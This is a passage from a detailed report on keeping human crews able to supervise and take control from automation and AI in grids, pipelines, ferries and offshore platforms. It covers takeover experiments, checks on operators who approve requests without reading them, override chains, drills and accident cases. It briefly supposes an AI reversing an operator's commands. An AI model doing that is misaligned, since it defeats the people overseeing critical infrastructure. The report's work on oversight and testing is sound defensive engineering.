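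Averaged over the other conditions, people took over too late 6% of the time with a warning and 31% of the time without one. A plan that covers only handovers, in which the machine detects the trouble and passes control to a person, therefore omits the harder case, in which the person has to start the takeover herself.

Operators could also take over in time and still handle the ferry badly. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still more than about 15 metres from both boats when it happened. They estimated that 69% of takeovers met this standard when operators had 60 seconds, and 20% when they had 20 seconds. After taking over, only about 12% of operators kept a safe distance throughout and carried out a plan. A planner who measures only how quickly operators press the button will therefore overestimate how well the crew performs.

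Contrary to expectation, navigators and gamers took over equally fast, and those who had watched for 30 minutes were not significantly slower than those who had watched for five. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), a separate report on the experiment, concludes that longer monitoring affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance.

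This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment ended after half an hour, which is roughly where Bainbridge puts the limit of attention. It doesn't show how operators would perform in the sixth hour of a night shift. The equal results for navigators and gamers also don't show that experience is useless, because steering a small ferry around two boats with a joystick is simpler than diagnosing problems on a gas platform.

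*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier, smaller trial with experienced seafarers. The trial put four master mariners and a ship's engineer in a prototype control station where each operator watched six ships. One operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks, and another participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Participants also complained that they couldn't feel the waves or hear the engines, and one had no sense of urgency as the situation developed. Five people are too few to estimate a failure rate, but these professionals struggled with things that would have been obvious even to a student on a ship's bridge.

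### Working with an AI adviser

Evidence on grid operators who use AI advice is much more limited. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an early neural-network adviser with one participant in a realistic control room at an American government laboratory. He solved seven simulated grid problems, such as the loss of a major line, with and without the adviser.

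He already remembered the solution to one problem. The other six took him 17% longer in total with the adviser than on his first attempts without it, a difference well within what chance could produce. The software identified grid locations by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate. It also recommended cutting off customers too often. Operators treat that as a last resort, and he solved every problem without it.

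In five of the seven problems, the operator trusted the adviser less than his written procedures on every measure. His trust did not recover even in two problems where the advice seemed to help and he fixed the grid with noticeably less intervention than without it.

One person's results with a tool that was far from finished can't show how operators in general respond, but they do show that overtrust isn't inevitable. An operator who finds early advice impractical may stop using it, and then the company has paid for a tool that gives her more to read. Bainbridge mentions an older experiment with a similar outcome, in which computer help made the whole system perform worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

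The same participant also made an error that no adviser would have prevented. In one problem he found a complete solution in the simulator's study mode, then left out a step on the live screen because he was confident the rest would be enough. Some equipment stayed outside its limits as a result. A confirmation screen that compares the tested plan with the commands the operator is about to send would catch the omission.

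### Approving requests without reviewing them

When an AI agent needs approval before it acts and most of its requests are sensible, the operator may get into the habit of confirming all of them.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a scenario in which a submarine technician reviews an AI's explanations of cybersecurity alerts, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Under enough pressure, the technician could stop looking at the display or approve whatever it shows. The paper proposes a design and a hypothesis but does not measure how often people do this. In a simulator trial of remote truck supervision with 15 participants, interviews suggested that some found the work easy because they just accepted the software's proposals.

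A company can measure how often its own operators approve requests without reading them, but it shouldn't use the approval rate, which barely differs between careful and inattentive reviewers. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of its requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%.

Response times are more informative. Suppose an agent sends 40 requests an hour and a proper check takes three minutes. If the log records one operator answering all 40 within the hour, she spent at most 90 seconds on each on average, so she can't have checked them all properly.

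The best way to test an operator's review is to plant wrong requests among the real ones and block them from reaching the equipment. If she approves 20 of 50 planted errors, she catches 60%. At that rate, if the agent sends 40 requests an hour and 2% are wrong, she would approve a real error about once every three hours. The planted errors should be plausible, because absurd ones show only whether she is paying minimal attention.

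Conklin and colleagues also propose that the system regularly make the operator review some of the cases the AI would otherwise handle alone, and keep all such cases for a later audit. This is sensible if there is time for it. Asking for fewer approvals probably does more good. At four requests an hour, three-minute checks take 20% of the operator's time, and she can read each request. The agent can handle the remaining actions within fixed limits, and the company should stop describing those as human-approved.

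### What keeps operators in practice

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This exercises their skill on the real equipment and keeps their picture of the process current. Her proposal rests on reasoning rather than a trial, but it fits the finding that people cope better with a breakdown when they have been choosing actions themselves. Nobody can run a generator's governor by hand, so on a grid the manual period has to cover decisions that take minutes. An operator could plan the next half-hour's instructions before she sees the optimiser's list, and then compare the two. This takes time, so the company should do it when the grid's operating margins are wide.

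Where manual periods are too risky, simulators have to replace them. According to Bainbridge, a crude simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. It should also run in real time if operators have to recognise a fault from how the readings change.

Drills should include faults in the automation itself, such as a model that wrongly shows a line as out of service, or an alarm list that has frozen without warning. The instructor shouldn't announce the fault or even say there will be one. Operators who know a failure is coming will look for it, which removes the hardest part of the task. But companies should keep such faults out of the live automation. Bainbridge warns that deliberately making the computer fail more often would teach operators to distrust it.

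Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends training operators in general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as responses to known ones. She observes that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. Drills that no procedure covers are a good way to practise these general strategies.

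Drills also provide the numbers for the time test. If the slowest competent operator needs seven minutes to diagnose a fault and the plan allows three, the company learns that the plan allows too little time, which is more useful than a pass mark.

Better displays can shorten diagnosis. At a minimum, a display should show the automation's target, the limits it is working within, how close it is to them and what it will do next. With the leaking tank, showing the valve position beside its maximum would reveal the trouble long before the level fell. The mariners in Man and colleagues' trials asked for cameras and sound from the ship so that they could check the instrument readings. Onnasch and colleagues looked across their experiments for direct evidence that displays improve takeover and found none, though they had too few studies to rule out an effect. Displays are still worth improving,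 but not as a substitute for practice.

Replacing the person on watch every half hour would suit the limit on attention, but the newcomer may need 15 to 30 minutes to understand the system's current state, so she would leave just as she became useful. Rotating tasks within the room avoids some of this problem. Two operators can swap between watching and planning while both follow the same units, and brief each other when they do. That requires at least two people on duty, which is another argument against a crew of one.

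Other useful work can keep operators alert through quiet hours, as Cheng and colleagues suggest based on research on drivers. The work should make operators look at the units they supervise, for example by having them plan tomorrow's outages or review alarms that a filter has hidden. In air traffic control, researchers gave supervisors fictional flights to route among real ones that the automation handled. The supervisors reported more concentration and less boredom, but some found the fictional flights distracting. The missed alarm in Man and colleagues' trials also suggests that extra work can distract operators, so they need an alarm they can hear and must be able to drop the work at once.

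### When takeovers become rare

A defender of small crews can reply that none of this matters if the automation keeps improving. Operators may get worse at taking over, but they will need to do it so seldom that the total harm still falls. This can be true, and a simple calculation shows when:

expected loss per year = takeovers needed per year × chance that a takeover fails × loss per failure

Suppose better automation cuts the takeovers needed from ten a year to one. The 6% and 31% from the ferry experiment stand in for the chances that a crew in practice and a crew out of practice will fail. The monetary figures are invented.

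| Situation | Takeovers needed per year | Chance of failure | Loss per failure | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older automation, practised crew | 10 | 6% | $1 million | $600,000 |
| Better automation, unpractised crew | 1 | 31% | $1 million | $310,000 |
| The same, but only severe cases remain | 1 | 31% | $3 million | $930,000 |
| Severe cases, with regular drills | 1 | 10% | $3 million | $300,000 |

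In the second row, the defender is right. The crew has become five times worse, but takeovers have become ten times rarer, so the loss falls by about half. In the third row, a threefold rise in the loss per failure makes the improved system worse than the old one. Such a rise is plausible because automation usually learns to handle the easy cases first, so the remaining ones are likely to be more serious.

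The last row shows that drills would save $630,000 a year if they cut the chance of failure from 31% to 10%, even though the crew uses the skill only once a year. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

The takeover rate is usually the least reliable number in such a calculation. Five years without a takeover is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 a year. Company records also tend to count the automation's requests for help but leave out the times it should have issued one and didn't.

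The case for accepting operators who are out of practice is strongest for equipment with a safe state. If a platform can reliably shut in its wells and wait, a failed takeover may mean losing a few days of production, and the owner can reasonably accept that risk. On a national grid, a failed takeover can end in a blackout. A low yearly average is little reassurance there, because the crew gets only one chance to take over when it is needed.

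## Providing and testing a manual override

An operator who has noticed a failure and knows the remedy still has to make the equipment carry it out. Proposals tend to describe the manual override as a button on her screen, but the button is only one part of a chain. The override works only if:

1. Someone on duty has the authority to use it.
2. She has a trustworthy indication of what the equipment is doing, from a source independent of the automation.
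3. Her command has a communication path to the site.
4. The equipment obeys.
5. If the path fails, someone can reach the site and operate the equipment there.

Suppose authority, indication, path and equipment each hold 95% of the time, independently of one another. An override from the control room then works 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time. A field team that succeeds 95% of the time can make up for a failed path or for equipment that ignores remote commands, which raises the figure to 90%:

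0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) × (1 − 0.95)) = 0.90

Almost all of the remaining 10% comes from operators who lack the authority to act or don't know that they need to. More field teams wouldn't help, because nobody would send them. (Independence is a generous assumption, since the storm that cuts a cable can also block the road.)

### Four ways to take control from the AI

The quickest manual override is to stop the AI, so that it sends no more commands and the equipment holds its last settings. This does not undo what the AI has already done. Stopping it after it has disconnected one line but before it connects another leaves the network in a state that nobody planned. Commands waiting in a queue may still go out, so the stop has to clear the queue. The operator also needs a list of what the AI has done and what it had left to do.

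Reverting to simpler automation gives control to fixed rules that engineers can check in advance. The work continues at machine speed, usually less efficiently.

In remote manual control, the operator sends each command herself. This suits decisions that take minutes, but it quickly fills a small crew's time. If each of 100 units needs four minutes of manual control an hour, that is 400 minutes of work, which would keep ten operators busy about 67% of the time, just under the 70% ceiling.

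Switching equipment by hand on site does not require a link to the control room. It is the slowest method, and the person doing it can see only that site.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, recommends that every process that uses AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. It also advises companies to set thresholds at which control defaults to a system without AI. A separate device should measure whether the AI has crossed such a threshold. A person should decide whether to return control to the AI, because otherwise control could switch back and forth.

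### When "off" is dangerous

A pipeline company that loses its remote control system can shut the pipeline down or keep pumping. According to PHMSA (2018), the American pipeline regulator, a company that plans to shut down needs only procedures for doing so safely and for monitoring the pipeline afterwards. One that plans to keep pumping needs a reliable way to monitor and operate the pipeline by hand, and the more of the pipeline it keeps running, the more manual capability it needs.

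A grid operator can't make that choice, because supply has to match demand continuously. Suppose the operator stops the AI in the morning, when demand is rising by 20 megawatts a minute. The power stations hold their last instructed output, so after ten minutes the grid is 200 megawatts short. The generators' governors cover the gap from reserve, but a reserve of 500 megawatts runs out 25 minutes after the AI stops. The frequency then keeps falling until protection systems cut off customers. These numbers are invented, but stopping the AI always leaves the crew with a deadline like this.

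A grid therefore needs a fallback controller that takes over within seconds. It can be plain software that calculates area control error and adjusts a few generators. In FERC (2017), the American energy regulator's staff studied how eight companies would restore a grid without their usual control systems. Some of them had built a backup program of this kind. Separate communication links supply it with data on the flows along lines to neighbouring grids. The companies built these programs to resume balancing after a blackout, so taking over from an AI in mid-operation would still need its own tests.

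Switching from the AI to the fallback can change output abruptly. If the fallback still has a power station set to 300 megawatts after the AI has raised it to 380, output drops by 80 megawatts at once. The fallback should run in the background all the time and track actual outputs, so that it starts from them when it takes over. Like the alarms that bypass the AI, it also needs its own measurements.

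### Where each link breaks

An operator's authority to stop the AI is least clear at night, when the manager who can approve a shutdown is asleep. She may also hesitate because stopping the AI costs money and a needless stop could count against her. The company should state in writing that the operator on duty may stop the AI without asking, and that nobody will penalise her for doing so in good faith. NERC's standard *Loss of Control Center Functionality* already requires grid companies to write down who decides to move to a backup control centre. If the AI comes from a supplier, the supplier may control the switch, so CISA advises buyers to settle in the contract when they can disable AI features. To test whether the operator can act alone, a supervisor can visit at three in the morning and ask her to stop the AI on the training system, using her own log-in. She passes if she does it without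 phoning anyone or looking for a password.

Operators can't rely on a screen to judge the AI if the AI supplies what the screen shows. For pipelines, PHMSA describes a check that would suit other infrastructure too. Staff compare each safety-related reading on the screen with the instrument in the field, and repeat the check whenever the instrument or its display is modified. Checking a sample of the modified points isn't enough. The most rigorous method is to operate the device and see whether the screen shows the change. Where that would disrupt the pipeline too much, staff can feed in an artificial signal as close to the device as possible. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses.

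The communication path breaks most easily when the operator's commands, the AI's commands and the telephones share a network or a power supply. PHMSA tells companies to run drills without any equipment that would probably be down in a real failure. Even a working telephone system can be too small. If staff at each of 30 sites phone in their readings every ten minutes and each call takes a minute, three people in the control room will do nothing but answer calls. Keeping each person below 70% utilisation would take five. FERC's staff recommend checking that backup voice systems can handle the extra traffic and giving operators help collecting the readings.

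Equipment may not respond to an operator's command because a valve has seized, the battery that works a circuit breaker is flat, or someone has left a local switch in the position that blocks remote commands. An AI may also reverse the command a few seconds later. The override has to block the AI's commands, and a brief test won't show whether it does. On a test system, the operator should send her command while the AI keeps requesting the opposite, and someone beside the equipment should confirm that the equipment stays as she set it through several of the AI's control cycles.

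The last link, a person at the site, depends on ordinary things like keys, drawings, fuel and current training.

### Merrimack Valley, 2018

In the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, Columbia Gas supplied homes through a low-pressure network. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5. Each station had a main regulator and a backup, and each regulator measured the pressure through its own sensing line.

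On 13 September 2018, contractors disconnected an old cast-iron main. At the Winthrop Avenue station, both regulators were still measuring the pressure in that main. As it dropped, they opened fully and let high-pressure gas into the network. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings, according to NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), the official accident report. It gives these times:

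| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:57 | Pressure in the network starts to rise suddenly |
| 16:04 | The company's monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, receives the first high-pressure alarm |
| 16:06 | The controller there phones the on-call technician in Massachusetts |
| 16:11 | The Lawrence fire department receives its first notice |
| 16:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears gas rushing through the regulators and isolates the station |
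| 17:08 | The field operations leader reaches the work site with a police escort through the traffic |
| 17:19 | He measures 2.5 pounds per square inch at a nearby home and recommends shutting down the network |
| 19:24 | He confirms that crews have closed all the valves |
| 06:27 | The company confirms that all 14 stations are fully shut |

The monitoring centre's own pressure sensors showed the rise while the regulators were measuring the wrong pipe, and the controller responded within two minutes. But the centre could only monitor the network, so the controller could not close a valve from there, and gas kept flowing through Winthrop Avenue for another 24 minutes.

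With a remote valve and the authority to use it, the controller could probably have cut off that station about twenty minutes earlier. That would not have prevented the first fires, which broke out at about the time of the first alarm. An automatic device measuring the pressure in the right main might have prevented them. The NTSB blamed the company's weak engineering management and named the lack of adequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor.

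The rest of the network wasn't shut down until over two hours after the leader recommended it. He had to phone the engineering department for a list of valves, and at each station his crews then checked with the engineers which valve to close. The company could have kept the list in every van, and a single unannounced drill would probably have revealed that it was missing.

Shutting a system down can be the safe choice and still do a great deal of harm. Turning off the gas stopped the danger, but it left 10,894 customers without supply, and it took until mid-December to restore it to most of them.

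### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders used the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to cut off about 225,000 customers. They struck all three companies within half an hour and disabled equipment that staff would have needed to restore supply. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) bases this account mostly on interviews with the companies, because the American investigators couldn't review the technical evidence themselves.

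After the cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid, staff at the three affected companies restored power within hours by switching manually at the substations. At one company, 30 substations were off for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, and SANS, a security training institute. Two months later, all three companies were still operating under restrictions.

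The remote path and the remote controls had failed together. The people on site were able to make up for both because the equipment still worked by hand and crews could reach it. E-ISAC and SANS note that distributors traditionally keep branch offices that support line crews. A company that closes those offices as it automates may save money for years before it needs them.

After the attack, CISA advised companies to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This is also a good assumption when planning for a faulty AI, which can undo the operator's commands without being hostile.

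E-ISAC and SANS recommend rehearsing how to cut remote access quickly, setting up alternative communications, and being able to run the grid as separate islands when some equipment is slow to recover. Cutting remote access also removes the operators' own remote control, so they first need to know how long it will take to get people to the sites.

### How long it takes to reach every site

Suppose a company has 30 sites and three field teams. Travel averages 45 minutes per site and the work there takes 20, which is enough to put the site under local control in a setting that will hold. Each team has ten sites:

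time = sites per team × (travel + work) = 10 × (45 + 20) = 650 minutes

The company therefore needs 10 hours and 50 minutes to put every site under manual control. The first three sites are ready after 65 minutes, and the average wait is almost six hours. Tasks that must be done in less than about an hour can't depend on these teams. For slower tasks, the planner should write the visiting order in advance, with the most urgent sites first.

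To finish in three hours, the company would need 15 teams, because each team could visit only two sites. The Ukrainian company presumably had more teams than the company in this example, or shorter journeys.

The calculation assumes that a team can leave once it has set the equipment. If someone must stay at each site to keep adjusting the equipment, three teams can control only three sites, and the other 27 never come under manual control. Staffing all 30 around the clock at 5.1 people per post would take 153 people.

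Telephone and road failures lengthen the work further. Suppose that without telephones, each team has to drive back to base after every site to report and get its next instruction, and that the base is also 45 minutes from each site. Suppose also that bad roads double every journey, and that the batteries at the sites last eight hours:

| Situation | Minutes per site | All 30 sites | Sites finished before the batteries run out |
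|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones and roads work | 65 | 10 h 50 min | 21 |
| No telephones | 110 | 18 h 20 min | 12 |
| Bad roads | 110 | 18 h 20 min | 12 |
| No telephones and bad roads | 200 | 33 h 20 min | 6 |
| The same, with printed orders in the vans | 110 | 18 h 20 min | 12 |

Printed orders save 15 hours in the worst case and cost almost nothing. They should include the visiting order, the switching steps and the conditions under which a team must stop and wait. Control room staff still won't know which sites are ready, so teams also need radios that don't rely on the public network. Teams can't work for 33 hours, or even 18, without relief, so the plan needs replacement teams and a way to call them in when their telephones don't work.

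The batteries matter because a site without power may have no working instruments or motors when the team arrives. FERC likewise recommends extending backup power at the substations most important for restoration, because the work takes longer without remote control.

All eight companies in that study said they could still carry out their restoration plans by sending staff to the sites, though more slowly. This is encouraging, but the companies were volunteers, the regulators had approached them partly because they seemed competent, and the conclusion rests on plans and discussions, not on a trial. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System and Supervisory Control* (2017), a reference document from a forum of North American transmission companies, covers the loss of both the main and backup control systems and calls operating without them a "Spare Tire" approach.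 A planner should ask any company with such a plan for the number of teams, the travel times and the date of the last drill.

### A test schedule

American rules set a useful minimum for testing. eCFR's *Control room management*, the federal rule for oil and other liquid pipelines, requires companies to test their communication plan for manual operation every calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests. NERC's standard requires grid companies to test their backup control arrangements every year for at least two continuous hours. It also allows up to two hours to get the backup fully working and requires a plan for the time in between. In the example of rising morning demand, the reserve would run out in the first half hour, so that interim plan needs testing as much as the backup does.

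Yearly tests leave faults hidden for a long time. If a fault shows up only in a test, it stays hidden for half the interval between tests on average:

share of time out of order = faults per year × years between tests / 2

A local control that fails once in ten years is out of order 5% of the time with yearly tests, and 0.4% with monthly ones. Not every part of the override can have a monthly test, because some tests interrupt supply or send people out at night. A reasonable schedule is:

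| When | Test | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Switch the AI off for an hour and run on the fallback controller | Control passes within seconds without a jump in output, and frequency and flows stay within normal limits |
| Every month | List all readings, alarms and controls that staff have bypassed or fixed at a set value | Each has a current reason, an owner and an expiry date |
| Every three months, without notice, sometimes at night | The operator takes one unit by hand from the control room, on a simulator if the live unit is too risky | She finishes within the time budget, with no help from outside the crew |
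| Twice a year at each site | A field team takes local control and operates the equipment | The equipment moves, the control room's screen agrees, and remote commands have no effect |
| Every year, without notice | The crew works a full shift with the AI off, including the morning rise in demand, while field teams deploy without the usual telephones | The crew meets every time budget, the teams keep to the planned times, and control returns to the AI smoothly |
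| After a change to the AI, the screens, the network or the crew | Repeat every test that the change could affect | The original criteria still hold |

The company should set the criteria for passing before the drill and judge the crew by its slowest result, not its average. If the supplier's engineer steps in and fixes a problem, the crew has failed that test, because the engineer won't be there on most nights.

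The site tests also provide evidence of reliability. Testing 30 sites twice a year gives 60 tests. If all of them succeed and the sites are alike, they would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that local control works at least 95% of the time. Five successful yearly drills alone would support a claim of only at least 55% at the same confidence.

Unannounced drills matter because a crew that expects a drill will charge the radios, print the valve list and ask a colleague to stay late. A supervisor who can end the drill should know about it beforehand and watch it, and live drills should wait for a day when the grid has ample reserve. The first few drills with the AI off should be announced, since a new fallback controller may be faulty. Even then, the crew should be whoever would normally be on duty, not the company's best operators.

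Switching off a good AI for drills costs money and adds risk, and owners may object for both reasons. If the AI saves $2,000 an hour, switching it off for one hour a month and one twelve-hour shift a year costs $48,000 annually. The company can choose a calm day for the drill and stop it if something goes wrong, but it can't do either when the AI fails by itself.

After a failed drill, PHMSA expects pipeline companies to correct the problem promptly and to check at the next drill that the correction worked. If the crew fails a drill with the AI off, a year is too long to wait for the next one. Until the crew passes a repeat drill, the company should add operators or reduce the number of units under the AI's control to what the crew has shown it can take back in time.

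## Checking the plan against offshore platforms and dams run from a distance

A crew can pass every drill in its first year and be much less capable by its tenth, after staff have changed and repairs have fallen behind schedule. Companies have run offshore platforms and hydroelectric reservoirs remotely for long enough to show how this decline happens.

### How an unmanned platform works

A normally unmanned platform has no permanent crew. Designers keep its equipment simple because someone eventually has to travel out to repair every extra pump or filter. They leave most of the processing to a larger platform or a plant ashore. Operators on land or on a neighbouring platform open and close wells, adjust the flow and monitor the platform through cameras. Maintenance teams visit in planned campaigns.

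The design depends on the platform having a safe state it can reach without the crew. The main shutdown valves stay open only while the control system holds them open, so if the power or the signal fails, they close and shut in the wells. The crew then only has to restart the platform.

### Valemon

Equinor's Valemon, a gas platform about 160 kilometres from Bergen, separates gas, light oil and water in a single stage and pipes the gas and oil to the neighbouring Kvitebjørn platform for further treatment. When production began in 2015, operators controlled Valemon from a room on board. In November 2017, Equinor, then called Statoil, opened a second control room in Bergen with the same screens. The company had already run two other platforms remotely, but Valemon was its first to be controlled from land.

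*Remote operation of Valemon* (Gjertsen, 2016) sets out the plan for running the Valemon platform from Bergen. If the platform loses contact with Bergen, it shuts down automatically. Two communication routes, separate from other networks, stay live at all times. (If each were down 1% of the time, independently, both would be down at once for about 53 minutes a year.) More than 150 cameras replace a field operator's rounds. A team of 17 does maintenance for two weeks, and the platform then stands empty for four. During that time, a team of five can come from Kvitebjørn if something needs attention.

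Two operators from a staff of 14 on seven shifts are on duty in Bergen day and night, according to Equinor's *Norway’s first platform to be remotely-operated from land* (2017). By the earlier calculation, two seats need just over ten people. Part of the difference is probably deliberate, because Gjertsen's plan had one of the seven shifts working offshore at any time, on a slow rotation. Participants at the meeting recorded by Human Factors in Control thought offshore experience was important, since someone without it finds it hard to imagine what a fault means for the people there.

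In 2015 Havtil judged the company's approach systematic. A Havtil audit (2017) found no breaches of the rules, only weak points such as the emergency organisation and shift handovers. By March 2026 Havtil had found five breaches. Equinor still rated the platform's condition as relatively good, but apart from the alarm problems and bypassed functions already described, much of what the inspectors found was gradual deterioration.

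Deluge valves release water over the equipment in a fire, and in November 2025 four of the nine on the Valemon platform failed a test. Equinor had been testing them every six months. If all nine worked at the previous test and the failures were spread evenly over those six months, the valves were out of order 22% of the time on average. Equinor replaced parts and tested again in February, when two of the same four failed. It now tests the valves at the start of every campaign, which is every six weeks, and all nine passed in March. At the old failure rate, the shorter interval would cut the time out of order to about 5%. Testing more often would require extra flights, whereas a resident crew could test the valves on any day.

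The valves that protect the main separator from overpressure needed two tests a year to meet their reliability target. Equinor carried out two a year, but some were up to ten months apart. When the gaps alternate between ten months and two, a fault stays hidden for 4.3 months on average, compared with three months if the tests are evenly spaced.

The staff ashore who look after Valemon also look after other platforms, and they spend less time on Valemon than on the others. Several told the inspectors that it was harder to visit. Operators had to work around parts of the control system because neither Equinor nor its supplier had people free to change it. Equinor had also decided not to repair some weakened safety barriers because it planned to close the platform in 2028 or 2029. A planned closure is a poor reason to leave a fault in place when the closing date keeps moving. In 2017 Equinor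 had expected Valemon to last until 2023, and it has since presented options for running it until 2033 or 2034.

None of this would show up in a staffing calculation or in a drill at the operators' desk. The audit report also gives no count of lost connections, automatic shutdowns or unplanned visits, so outsiders can't tell how often remote operation itself has failed.

### What removing people gains

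The benefit of keeping people away from fires, explosions and helicopter flights depends on how many hours they would otherwise have spent aboard. Engineers express the danger as a fatal accident rate (FAR), the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure:

expected deaths per year = people aboard × hours aboard per year × FAR / 100,000,000

Equinor's limit for the most exposed groups on Valemon is 25 deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. At that limit, a crew of 17 aboard all year would have 0.037 deaths a year, or one in about 27 years. If the 17 were aboard for only two weeks in six, there would be one death in about 81 years. The company's calculated risk was well inside the limit, so the actual death rates should be lower, but the rate with a year-round crew would still be three times as high.

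Total risk to workers falls because the platform has one crew instead of three. Each remaining worker still spends two weeks in six aboard, so her own risk doesn't fall. If each hour aboard became three times as dangerous, total risk would be the same as it was with three crews.

Visits to a platform without a resident crew can become more dangerous because designers leave out equipment that a resident crew would have. The Norwegian company Aker BP says that Munin, a new platform it is building, has no helideck, living quarters or lifeboats. Workers cross a gangway from a ship, which avoids a helicopter landing. If they can't use the gangway, they have a single escape chute down to life rafts. Havtil's *Aker BP* (2026) reports that wind and current could push the rafts in among the platform's legs, so the ship's small boats would have to tow them clear. When the inspectors visited, nobody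 had tested towing a full raft in real seas.

A count of helicopter trips should also include call-outs. Three crews of 17 taking turns on Valemon would make 102 passenger trips in six weeks, while a single campaign, with the platform empty for the other four weeks, makes 34. Each call-out of the five-person team from Kvitebjørn adds ten. Seven call-outs in those four weeks would therefore cancel the saving in trips, although the flight between the two platforms is much shorter than the one from land. Havtil found that Equinor's 2014 risk analysis assumed everyone worked the regular rotation. It therefore did not describe the risk to the call-out team, which depends on how often the team is called out.

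Moving only the control room ashore removes very few people from the platform. When Aker BP won approval to control its Ivar Aasen platform from land, only four of the roughly 70 people working there were control room operators, according to AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*. The safety argument depends mostly on cutting maintenance hours, so a proposal that claims fewer people at risk should show the expected number of visits, including unplanned ones. Reviewers can also ask whether safety was the reason for the change. Gjertsen's reasons for moving Valemon's control ashore were lower costs, more efficient maintenance and experience for later projects, and he treated safety as something the move must not make worse.

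### Yggdrasil

A small crew will have much more to oversee at Aker BP's Yggdrasil development in the North Sea, where two operators in a control room on land will eventually run three platforms and several groups of seabed wells. Two of the platforms, Munin and the wellhead platform Hugin B, have no permanent crew. The third, Hugin A, has a drilling rig and living quarters, but Aker BP hopes to leave it empty for four weeks in six after the first few years.

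In late 2026 this is still a plan. Hugin B's topside, the part that carries the equipment, left the yard on 6 July, according to Offshore Engineer's *Hugin B Platform Topside En Route to North Sea Development* (2026). Aker BP's head of operations for the field expects first production in 2027, according to the shipbuilder Ulstein.

The operators will rely on about 1,800 automated sequences, most of them for wells. Each runs a fixed series of steps at the press of a button, so engineers can check them one by one, and Aker BP does so in a simulator. However, Havtil (2026) found in May that the company had not tested how operators cope when several sequences run at once. There are about 1.6 million possible pairs, too many to test, though most would never affect each other. The company therefore needs written criteria for choosing which combinations to try. At the time of the audit, it explained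 its design criteria to the inspectors mostly orally.

A 2025 workload study found that operators could find the job mentally demanding and face conflicting tasks. It listed high workload as a risk even though it assumed that the digital tools still in development would work as intended. A planner should treat these findings as the favourable case and repeat the study with one or two of the tools out of service.

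Aker BP had already built the control room and decided on the staffing. The study of human factors (how people work with the equipment and with each other) it could show the inspectors was from 2024 and contained little about the new tools. That study recommended another, which Aker BP plans to do once the platforms are running. By then, it can still use the results to change procedures and screens, but changing the room or the number of operators will be expensive.

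Support engineers will sit next to the control room, which could be an easy way to cover a surge. But the company had not decided when the operators should call on them or what they would do. The control room's partition also does not dampen noise, and the inspectors could clearly hear conversations from the neighbouring work areas.

All three platforms will also get their power from shore and depend on the same control centre, so a failure in the centre or its links could affect the whole field at once. Havtil says that such a failure can directly affect the crew's ability to bring the platforms to a safe state, and that the safety functions therefore need to be more strictly independent. Aker BP told the inspectors that its process shutdown functions don't use the sensors that serve ordinary control. Keeping the two separate is the right principle, but the audit also found a breach concerning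 the emergency disconnect function. Havtil asked for a response to its findings by 31 August 2026.

An empty platform also needs equipment that rarely breaks down, according to an interview in Offshore's *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management*. On Munin, though, Havtil found exposed earthing connections with too little protection against damage and corrosion, and each one that fails gives a visiting team more work.

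### Late analysis and unclear responsibility

Yggdrasil isn't an isolated case. SINTEF (2025), the Norwegian research institute behind a widely used method for checking control rooms, cites research that found human factors get too little attention in both development projects and daily operation. Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations*, a review with a SINTEF co-author, report that projects often leave human factors experts out of the early design. They mention an oil and gas platform where the company involved users too little from the start. It had to evacuate the platform, which stayed closed for several months.

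Saghafian and colleagues found little empirical evidence that specific design measures work, and only nine papers on the petroleum industry met their review's criteria. The case for early involvement is still reasonable, because a company can change a drawing more cheaply than a finished control room.

Remote operation also divides one platform's work among more groups. At Valemon, operators in Bergen control the process, while staff on Kvitebjørn approve work permits and manage emergencies. On Munin, the ship is part of the escape route, but Aker BP was still working out who owned some of the ship's safety requirements when Havtil visited in spring 2026. The people on Munin and the ship knew of no training plan for the relevant emergencies, apart from one joint exercise in May. It was also unclear who on the bridge had enough training to disconnect the gangway in an emergency. A crew ashore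 can't make up for gaps in the ship's emergency training, but Aker BP still had time to correct these problems before production started.

### Taum Sauk, 2005

The Taum Sauk pumped-storage plant in Missouri used spare electricity at night to pump water up to a reservoir on a mountain, and by day it let the water run back down through turbines. The electricity company AmerenUE ran it from another power station, on instructions from dispatchers in St Louis (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*). Nobody was on site during the nightly filling, according to the *Southeast Missourian*. The reservoir had no spillway to carry off excess water, so only the level sensors and the operators could prevent an overflow.

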